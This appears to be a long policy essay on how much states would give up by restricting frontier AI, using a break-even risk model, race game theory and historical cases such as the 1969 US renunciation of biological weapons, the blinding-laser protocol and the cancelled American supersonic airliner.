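| Actor | What it could gain | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A broad group of countries | Most of the avoided climate damage, $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Countries would have to agree on a controversial step |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year on top of its present climate policies, or in place of them | Nobody has measured the risks outdoors |
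| A coastal city | Less flooding | Levees and dikes cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection for its market | Customers and governments might punish it |

A large country would therefore keep between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the worldwide benefit. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so $10 billion is roughly 0.03 per cent of its output, not much more than the cost of the 1985 limit on lead in petrol. On these figures, geoengineering is of marginal value to the countries most able to use it, although its value to the world might be enormous.

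Challenge trials are better evidence of restraint. As Korzekwa points out, Pfizer and Moderna had little to gain from selling the same doses two months earlier. Governments had strong reasons to want faster trials, because an earlier vaccine would have saved their citizens' lives and let them reopen their economies sooner, but they still left the ethical rules in place. How much they lost depends on how many months challenge trials would have saved, which is disputed.

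The developers and states that make decisions about AI expect to keep much of the gain from it. Developers can charge for the use of their models, and states hope for faster growth and stronger armed forces than their rivals. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Competition between developers may pass much of the gain on to their customers, but governments would still benefit through taxes and military power. Much of the possible harm would fall on other people, so a developer could profit from a system that made the world worse off. By contrast, if a country paid for geoengineering, most of the benefit would go to other countries.

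Maas also sees differences that make AI harder to restrain. States found it easier to abandon projects that were far from completion, had uncertain rewards and yielded nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, and he thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work for AI, because that taboo took hold when the field was small and at an early stage, while many AI researchers have already invested their careers in the subject.

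## The view that only the dangerous part of AI would have to be given up

AI may already be central to growth and military power, or may soon become so. Supporters of the third view can accept this and still deny that it settles whether past bans are precedents, because states would lose only the value that the restricted systems add to what legal AI provides.

### What the proposals would ban and allow

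In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls tool AI, could stay. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but does only one job, while a question-answering program can cover any subject but takes no action. Developers who combined all three properties would need a licence based on evidence of safety, and would be liable for any harm even if nobody could prove them at fault. As a backstop, governments would cap the computation behind any model at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and its running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No developer had used that much computation to train a model when he wrote.

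Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Officials could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because these would let developers build stronger models within the limit.

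Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, propose banning only superintelligence. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), Browne asks Britain to prohibit its development at home and then gather a coalition for a worldwide ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti proposes export controls and sanctions against countries that try to build it anyway. Both argue that no state has an interest in anyone building AI that nobody can control, and Miotti adds that this includes the state's own developers. Neither says how far short of superintelligence developers would have to stop.

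How much would have to be given up depends largely on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so their treaty would also prevent many useful and harmless models.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a government is choosing between stopping at the limit and going on. Let D be the added value of the restricted systems if all goes well, L the loss if they cause a catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe. Going on brings a gain of D with probability 1 − p and a loss of L with probability p. On average it pays only if

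(1 − p)D > pL, which is the same as p < D/(D + L).

The break-even risk, D/(D + L), is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going on is still worthwhile. If D is 10 and L is 100, it is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If D rises to 100 and L stays the same, it is 50 per cent.

The total value of AI does not appear in the formula because A, the value of the AI that stays legal, cancels out. A country that stops has A, and a country that goes on and succeeds has A + D. A affects the break-even risk only through L, because a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of the legal AI. A society that depends more on the AI it already has should therefore accept less risk to get more. For example, if A grew by 50 while D stayed at 10, L would rise from 100 to 150 and the break-even risk would fall from 9 per cent to about 6.

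Evidence that AI as a whole is economically central therefore does not show whether the economic cost of a limit would be large or small. The growth that Barnett and colleagues expect comes mainly from replacing human labour altogether, and the limit may well prohibit the systems that could do this.

Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. By the formula, they are right whenever L is more than nine times D, which is easy to accept for anyone who counts all future generations in L. The claim that no state has an interest in uncontrollable AI assumes that p is close to 1, which makes D irrelevant. Browne and Miotti base this claim on warnings from leading scientists and on the lack of any known method of control. This is good evidence of a serious risk, but not of near-certainty. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft treaty, 38 per cent of the AI researchers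 who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower.

### When restraint is stable between rivals

The formula describes a single decision-maker, but if one country stops, its rival may continue. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, described a simple race between two countries. One country believes the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If humanity survives, the winner dominates the world. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent, and the world that follows is somewhere between one dominated by the first country and one dominated by its rival.

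A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, because winning would lower the risk and lead to a better world for that country. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

Whether dominance is worth that risk depends on how much the first country values each outcome, which Carlsmith does not specify. Suppose it values a world it dominates at 100, a shared world at 70, a world its rival dominates at 40, and extinction at 0, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both rush. The table gives the average result for the first country.

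| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 (90% of 70) | 16 (40% of 40) |
| Country rushes | 50 (50% of 100) | 33 (the average of 50 and 16) |

If the rival sees the choice the same way, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because a country would lose by being the only one to rush or the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. People more often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this comparison can make cooperation look harder than it is, and that countries that assume a rival will defect may cause it to.

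Restraint is stable here only if the country values a shared world at more than about 56. If it valued that world at 50, holding back would be worth 45, and the country would rush even if it trusted its rival completely. Both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, but they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need penalties to keep to an agreement.

Even in a stag hunt, the country's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cheat. If it values a shared world at 70, it should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly rushing is below 43 per cent. If it values a shared world at 60, that chance has to be below 19 per cent. By lowering that chance, inspections can make restraint rational for countries that do not trust each other, and most of the draft treaty is about chips, inspections and enforcement.

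Military importance weakens the third view. Superintelligence might add little to the world's welfare and still give one state power over another, and a state will count that power in its own D. Some states would also lose more than others. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

### Whether tools could replace autonomous AI

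The economic part of D depends on whether people with good tools can adequately replace autonomous AI. Aguirre thinks such people can achieve almost everything humanity wants. One of his examples is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He argues that medical researchers with tools like this could make enormous progress. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth even if no larger models followed. Aguirre concedes that curing every disease would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost".

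Webb's estimate concerns the value of what would stay legal, so it is not evidence that D is small. AlphaFold is better evidence, but only for one well-defined scientific task. Barnett and colleagues object that assistive AI still needs a person, and this objection applies to these tools as well. If tools did 90 per cent of every worker's tasks, each worker could produce at most ten times as much as before, and the number of workers would still limit output. Autonomous systems would not have this limit, because their owners could run more of them by adding chips. The Mechanize argument is therefore the stronger one on growth, and D could be very large.

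Much of that growth might not reach most people. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation raises wages up to a point. After that point, productivity keeps rising, but wages collapse because AI replaces workers entirely. A government that answers to those workers might put D well below what forecasts of national output suggest.

Carlsmith agrees that harmless systems could provide many of the benefits, but guesses that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes. He sees reliance on tools as a stage on the way to safe superintelligence. He thinks that if humanity never went further, the loss of benefits could be a catastrophe.

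It is also hard to ensure that AI tools remain tools. Aguirre acknowledges in a note that greatly improving a system in one of his three properties tends to improve it in the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A limit strict enough to be reliable would probably also exclude some useful tools.

A fixed limit on computation would also become less effective as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, within about four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Governments would have to either keep lowering the limit, which would restrict more and more harmless work, or stop the research that makes training more efficient. The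 treaty bans this research, although its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Carlsmith doubts that one country could verify that another was obeying such a ban. He thinks that limits on computation could probably hold for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

### Disagreement about the risk

Some opponents reject the premise that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Daniel Castro calls the case for a ban speculation and says that today's systems are tools, not autonomous threats. He would monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead. For someone who puts p at 1 per cent and L at 100, any D above about 1 justifies going on.

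Governments need to agree only on whether the risk exceeds the break-even point, not on its exact size. If that point is 9 per cent, a state that estimates the risk at 15 per cent and one that estimates it at 60 per cent will both want to stop. If it is 50 per cent, they will disagree. A small D therefore makes a treaty easier to reach, because each state gives up less and disagreements about the risk matter less.

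Decision-makers also differ in what they stand to lose. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A selfish actor leaves most of the world's losses out of L, and if they also expect wealth or power from success, their D is larger too.

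Disagreement about the risk could defeat even a well-designed treaty. Carlsmith points out that a government which does not believe in the risk may rush regardless of what its rival does, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. In that case the game is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone would not help. He expects opinions to shift as AI changes people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates. Scher and colleagues also rely on such a shift, since they judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

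### The cost of delay

Most of these proposals would restrict superintelligence only until people know how to build it safely. Aguirre argues that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits after a wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) emphasises the people who would die before then. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

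His simplest model is an instance of the break-even formula. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded. D is then 1,360 years and L is 40, which gives a break-even risk of 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

L is so small because Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Olle Häggström objects to this omission in *Full speed ahead!*. He also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He offers no survey to support his guess about what people would accept, but a government clearly could not accept a 97 per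 cent risk on behalf of everyone who might be affected.

Bostrom goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk at the start, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Roughly speaking, people should wait as long as another year reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying in that year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent, the rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent and halves each year, the best delay is just under four years.

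Carlsmith thinks that an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies the same rate. The higher rate spreads deaths evenly over time, although many people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Carlsmith's figure is better for short delays, and using it in Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since death rates rise as a population ages, but it shows how much the case for haste depends on the assumed death rate.

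Carlsmith assumes that civilisation as a whole faces a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from existential catastrophes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks a reduction of this size is easy to achieve for at least a few years.

A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, is harder to justify on these figures. A 20 per cent risk can fall by one percentage point a year for at most 20 years, and at current rates about 1.2 billion people would die in that time. People who give great weight to future generations could still defend such a halt, because they would need a much smaller yearly reduction in risk to justify it.

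Proposals also differ on when to pause. Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully. He reasons that researchers can learn most from the real system. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system. They argue that once it existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and it might speed up AI research enough to undo the limits on computation. Bostrom's plan would delay the benefits less, but it is safe only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

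Bostrom also warns that a pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or allow chips and algorithms to improve so much that progress is explosive when the pause ends. The pause might never end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Carlsmith objects to very high absolute standards for ending a pause, because the world remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime. If states never met the conditions, they would lose D entirely, not just the benefit of having it sooner.

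## Biological weapons and blinding lasers: how much armies gave up

Biological weapons and blinding lasers are good cases for testing the objection because American officials recorded their views of each weapon shortly before their government gave it up. Their papers make it possible to judge the military loss without relying on hindsight.

### What the United States gave up in 1969

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) uses declassified papers to show that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of them. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and accidents at home had added to the controversy. On 25 November President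 Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to make people ill. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, renamed what was left "The Biological Research Program" and limited it to defensive work.

A month earlier, the staff of the National Security Council had summarised the arguments for senior officials in a top-secret paper, which was not meant to win over the public. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation would be slow, because the government would have to recognise an outbreak as an attack before striking back, then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant. Incapacitating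 agents offered an advantage only against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

These doubts were about whether the weapons were useful, not whether they worked. A small quantity of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, according to the full review, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969). Trials in the Pacific also suggested that the weapons worked. In 1965 American jets sprayed the germs that cause tularaemia and Q fever near boats carrying monkeys. In 1968 the military tested a bacterial toxin that causes severe food poisoning, and calculated that a single weapon could have produced 30 per cent casualties over 2,400 square kilometres. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had come to fruition after 25 years of effort just when Nixon ended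 it. The technology had therefore probably not failed when the programme was cancelled.

Still, the arsenal was small. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of a defence budget of about $80 billion. The armed forces had only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles that could deliver biological agents. Research spending had peaked at $39 million in fiscal year 1964, and the Pentagon had since cut it to about $30 million. Keeping a full capability would have required expanding the programme, which every agency opposed except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

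Some of the people who judged the weapons useless also wanted to end the programme for other reasons. The president's science advisers had already recommended destroying the stocks. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a critic of the programme, had sent studies to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague of Meselson's. The White House hoped for good publicity, and the National Security Council staff listed political disadvantages for every option that kept an offensive programme.

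But politics does not explain why Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. They were at least as controversial, and their programme cost nearly five times as much, yet he kept a stock of lethal chemicals for retaliation. Lethal chemicals act fast enough to affect a battle, and some officials thought that the United States needed them to deter a Soviet chemical attack. The officials who conducted the review recommended giving up biological weapons, which had little military use, and keeping chemical weapons, which had more. This fits the objection.

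The objection applies less well to toxins. These are poisons that living things produce, so officials could not agree whether to class them as chemical or biological, and Nixon had left them out of his November decision. In a memorandum reprinted in Air University's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, Kissinger advised him to give up toxins made by biological processes but keep the option of synthesising them. Kissinger doubted that toxins would be very useful, but did not want to rule out "what may be a useful weapon system" before anyone knew its potential. He also feared that renouncing one synthetic chemical would lead to demands to renounce them all. In February 1970 Nixon gave up both kinds. Watts found that uncertainty about a weapon's value makes states reluctant to restrict it, but Nixon accepted that uncertainty against Kissinger's advice. He probably gave up little,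 since the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in the programme worth developing.

### A useless weapon or a cheap equaliser

Another common explanation for the American decision is that biological weapons could give a poor country a cheap way to threaten a superpower, so the United States had an interest in nobody having them. People often confuse this with the claim that the weapons were useless, but a weapon useless to everyone could not threaten a superpower.

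Both explanations can be true if the weapon's value depended on who owned it. The United States gained little from another means of killing a city's population because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but a country without nuclear weapons had no such substitute. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that a state with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude biological weapons, that much of the technology was in open publications, and that some existing pharmaceutical plants could make the agents.

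The two explanations imply different losses. If the weapons were merely useless, the United States gave up almost nothing. If they were an equaliser, it gained from a general ban, because it kept its nuclear weapons while weaker states gave up their nearest alternative. Those states would then have made the sacrifice, but it was still modest in 1969, since the National Security Council staff knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security. Most countries that joined the later treaty had no biological arsenal and gave up only the option of building one.

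The evidence that uselessness was the motive is stronger for 1969. The staff objected to keeping the weapons because of their limited military value and political drawbacks, and did not argue that renunciation would stop other countries from arming. But the idea that American restraint could discourage others was already circulating in the government. A policy draft from Lyndon Johnson's presidency, published by the State Department, started from the hypothesis that the spread of these weapons to new states was against the national interest. It proposed policies to reduce the risk that American actions would encourage others to acquire them. Unilateral renunciation served that aim, even though it disarmed no other country, because other governments could no longer take the American programme as a sign that the weapons were worth having.

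The equaliser motive is a poor guide to frontier AI because the states that lead in AI would be giving up their own advantage, as Scher and colleagues admit for the United States. The motive did influence the ban on blinding lasers, and it might apply to cheap AI weapons that small states or armed groups could copy.

### The Soviet programme after the convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that used pharmaceutical work as cover for developing biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in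 Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

A programme of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that biological weapons were marginal. The Soviet Union, like the United States, had thousands of nuclear warheads as a substitute, but its leaders still thought biological weapons worth a large workforce and the risk of exposure. By the first of the four measures, which is how valuable people thought the weapons were at the time, they were marginal in Washington but not in Moscow.

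Soviet leaders may have been wrong about the usefulness of biological weapons, or may have been reacting to a threat that no longer existed. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler reports that such episodes led the Soviets to suspect that the United States had never stopped its programme. If fear of the United States drove Soviet spending, that spending is weak evidence that the weapons were useful. The American doubts about the weapons' delayed effects and how well they could be controlled also applied to Soviet weapons.

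Even so, the Soviet case supports Barnett and colleagues more than it supports their critics. The United States saw little value in the weapons and gave them up, while the Soviet Union saw more value in them and violated the treaty it had signed. Two countries are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if states renounce only what they consider marginal.

The United States lost little from Soviet cheating. The National Security Council staff had concluded in 1969 that a biological arsenal would be no use in responding to a biological attack. The United States was therefore better off without one whatever the Soviet Union did, so it was in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Nixon could give up the arsenal before there was a treaty, and his successors did not rebuild it when they learned the extent of the Soviet programme. A state that had given up something it needed to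 keep level with its rival would have had a strong reason to leave the treaty when it discovered that the rival had 60,000 people working in secret. The convention's survival without inspections is thus poor evidence that an AI treaty could survive without them.

The convention still has no monitoring system. In 2001 the United States refused to sign a protocol that would have added one. The government doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and worried that monitoring would expose its defensive research and companies' secrets. Defensive research can include studying how an attacker might use a germ, which makes it hard to tell from a weapons programme.

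### The American laser programmes

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. In the mid-1970s American companies started work on lasers to attack sensors and eyes. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, traces the programmes that followed. Martin Marietta built Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser, and three other firms competed to make a portable weapon. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding any system. It had sent two Stingrays to the Gulf War in 1991, but had since taken them apart.

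The most advanced portable weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System, made by Lockheed Sanders. The army planned to buy about 2,500 for $275 million, at $85,000 to $100,000 each. It signed the first production contract on 31 August 1995, for 50 working weapons and 25 training models. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. On 5 October his deputy cancelled the programme, and eight days later the states meeting in Vienna adopted Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers.

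The planned purchase is a better guide to what the army gave up than the $400 million, which was gone whatever the government decided. It suggests that the army thought the weapons worth at least $275 million, about 0.1 per cent of one year's defence budget. The army was still working out how to use them when it ordered the first batch, though some military studies had called such lasers "highly effective force multipliers". Perry found that few senior officers thought deliberate blinding either useful or appropriate. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there was no identifiable military need for it.

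Peters attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the ban, so she had an interest in showing that the weapons were of little use. But her practical objections are plausible. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken the beam, and the operator may not know whether it has hit anyone. American forces already had accurate guns and guided missiles, which had some but not all of these drawbacks.

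Crootof argues that states gave up little, and she points to another substitute, the dazzler, a laser that blinds people temporarily. She says dazzlers can often achieve the same military aim, and American forces used them in Iraq. But that was in the decade after the ban. In the early 1990s, experts consulted by the International Committee of the Red Cross thought it almost impossible to make a laser that was certain only to dazzle. By March 1995 the Pentagon had looked into lasers that would impair vision temporarily, but it was not funding the work. When states agreed to the ban, the real substitutes were ordinary weapons.

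American forces also feared becoming targets. Soldiers look through binoculars and gun sights, which concentrate a laser beam and make the injury worse. The US Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could stop its troops from looking towards the enemy at all. Soviet ships had already pointed lasers at American aircraft, and in 1989 the two countries agreed not to use lasers in ways that might harm each other's forces in peacetime. In 1995 a Chinese state company, Norinco, was advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes. Armies that relied more on optical equipment therefore gained more from a ban on other countries' blinding lasers.

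These fears did not change American policy until September 1995. Army lawyers had advised in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful, and more humane than the injuries comparable weapons cause. In February 1995 President Bill Clinton told members of Congress that negotiations on lasers would distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. By then at least 25 governments supported a ban. The military would have lost about as much by giving up the weapon in February as in September, so the small size of that loss alone cannot explain why the government changed its mind. Public pressure and the approaching conference probably mattered too.

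### What Protocol IV left legal

The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It applies to "unenhanced vision," meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The table shows how much the protocol leaves out.

| Laser | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | States may not use or transfer it, but may develop and produce it |
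| Rangefinder or target designator | Legal, with all feasible precautions against blinding |
| Laser aimed at sensors, binoculars or gun sights | Legal, even if it blinds someone incidentally |
| Dazzler | Legal, unless its design is meant to cause permanent blindness |
| Laser that burns or kills | Legal under the ordinary laws of war |

In the final week, negotiators added the exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment. A beam aimed at a pair of binoculars passes through and injures the eye before it damages the glass, so Peters argues that nobody could honestly call the injury incidental. France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of war, which would have resolved this problem. The United States and Britain refused because they feared that their soldiers might face war crimes charges for blinding someone by accident.

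The Pentagon described the cancelled Laser Countermeasure System as a device for finding and destroying enemy optics. If that description was accurate, the protocol would probably have allowed the system, so the United States gave up somewhat more than the protocol required. Perry also said that the Pentagon did not intend to develop weapons it could not use, although the protocol did not ban the research.

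A critic of such bans complains in Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* that an army may burn a man to death with a laser but may not blind him. That distinction is hard to defend on grounds of suffering, but it shows how little military power the negotiators were willing to give up, since they left alone every use of lasers that armies valued highly.

As of 2015, Crootof knew of no violation. Later accusations concern incidents that may fall outside the ban. In 2018 the United States said that Chinese lasers near Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two airmen, and in 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of a Philippine vessel's crew. China rejected both charges. In November 2025 Britain said that a Russian ship had pointed lasers at British pilots. None of these incidents proves a breach, because the accusers would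 have to show that the lasers were designed to blind permanently. Armies have also begun to deploy much stronger lasers that burn through drones. Stray light from these can damage eyes too, but the protocol permits incidental injuries.

### The ban as a model for autonomous weapons

In November 2015, the campaigners who had helped win the laser ban proposed it as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argues that states acted in 1995 on the same concerns that people now raise about "killer robots", namely that the weapon offended the public conscience, that it threatened civilians, and that existing law was unclear. The ban was also narrow, so it left useful technology alone. Armies kept improving laser-guided weapons, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

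Experts at the Red Cross meetings had predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch says this prediction helped to persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The Red Cross also expected mass production to make a blinding laser as cheap as a rifle. That forecast was far from certain, since the American army was about to pay at least $85,000 for each of its own, but it gave armies a reason to see the ban as protection as well as a loss.

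Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could transform it, and argues that this makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That may well be true, but states will also be more reluctant to give up a weapon that would transform war. Crootof criticised the report for passing over this reluctance, and she is right that it makes a ban less likely. Human Rights Watch also suggests that the stigma of the ban may help explain why no state, even outside the treaty, had produced blinding lasers or used them in war. Norinco's advertising casts doubt on the claim about production. And if the weapons were as unhelpful as Perry's officers thought, armies had little reason to use them even without the stigma.

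The laser ban therefore fits the objection closely on military value, although the army had wanted the weapon enough to order it. The ban is a better precedent for giving up one dangerous part of a valuable technology. Lasers were already important to modern armies in 1995, and the ban took away only the small added value of one kind of weapon.

The negotiators managed this by defining the banned weapons by their intended purpose rather than by laser power. The American military believed that some states wanted to convert commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors, but the protocol left those lasers on the market. A government could accept that risk because a few converted rangefinders would not decide a war. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from acquiring the capability to build superintelligence, so their treaty would have to limit the training of powerful models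 regardless of what developers intended to do with them.

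## Supersonic airliners and CFCs: how much industry gave up

Supersonic airliners and CFCs were commercial products, whereas hardly anyone made money from biological weapons or blinding lasers. In the 1960s many people expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, and by 1987 almost every American kitchen had a refrigerator that used CFCs.

### The aircraft that Congress stopped

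Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency, cited the project in pressing President John F. Kennedy for an American rival. According to Horwitch, a historian of the programme, Halaby warned that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and end the country's leadership in civil aviation. Kennedy committed the government to an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, within days of Pan American taking options on six Concordes. He capped public spending at $750 million, which he expected to cover 75 per cent of the cost.

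Boeing won the competition with the 2707, a design for more than 200 passengers. The FAA expected airlines to buy about 500 aircraft by 1990. At around $40 million each, sales would have totalled about $20 billion. Spread over 15 years, annual sales would have equalled about 0.1 per cent of American output in 1971. The agency was promoting the aircraft, so its forecast was more likely to be too high than too low.

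In March 1971 the House of Representatives narrowly voted to stop funding for the supersonic airliner, and the Senate followed by 51 votes to 46. The House voted in May to restore it, but the Senate refused again, by 58 to 37. By then the government had spent roughly $1 billion, and Boeing had not finished a prototype.

Opponents disliked the noise and the cost. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. Supporters replied that military jets had been flying that fast for years. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* says they played down how much smaller those jets were and that they usually broke the sound barrier only in short bursts. Economists who disagreed as widely as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy, and in 1969 a panel of scientists advising President Nixon had recommended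 ending it.

Congress withdrew public money but did not forbid Boeing to build its supersonic airliner. No private investor paid to finish it, which suggests that investors thought the likely profits too small for the risk. Airlines also had a good substitute in Boeing's own 747, which entered service in January 1970. The 747 took about seven hours to cross the Atlantic, twice as long as Concorde would, but it carried more than three times as many people and burned much less fuel per passenger.

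Even so, Congress showed some real restraint. Concorde and its Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, had both flown by 1971, so Congress stopped the American project while rivals were ahead, and against the president's wishes. Its members could not be sure that both rivals would fail commercially. From Dafoe's argument about competition, one would expect the opposite vote. But three senators could have reversed the Senate's decision in March by changing sides, so it is weak evidence of how legislatures usually behave.

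### Concorde and the ban over land

The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1970 and adopted it in 1973. The aim was to protect people from sonic booms, not to limit speed, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Researchers had not been able to identify an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could reliably keep booms from reaching the ground, so the agency prohibited these flights unless they had special permission. It left ocean routes open, and in 1978 it exempted Concordes that flew before 1980 from its take-off and landing noise limits.

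The American airlines Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, about two months before the FAA adopted the ban. They had known of the proposal for nearly three years, so it may still have influenced them. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought the aircraft, and they put 14 into service. Development cost the British and French governments more than £1 billion, several times the 1962 estimate.

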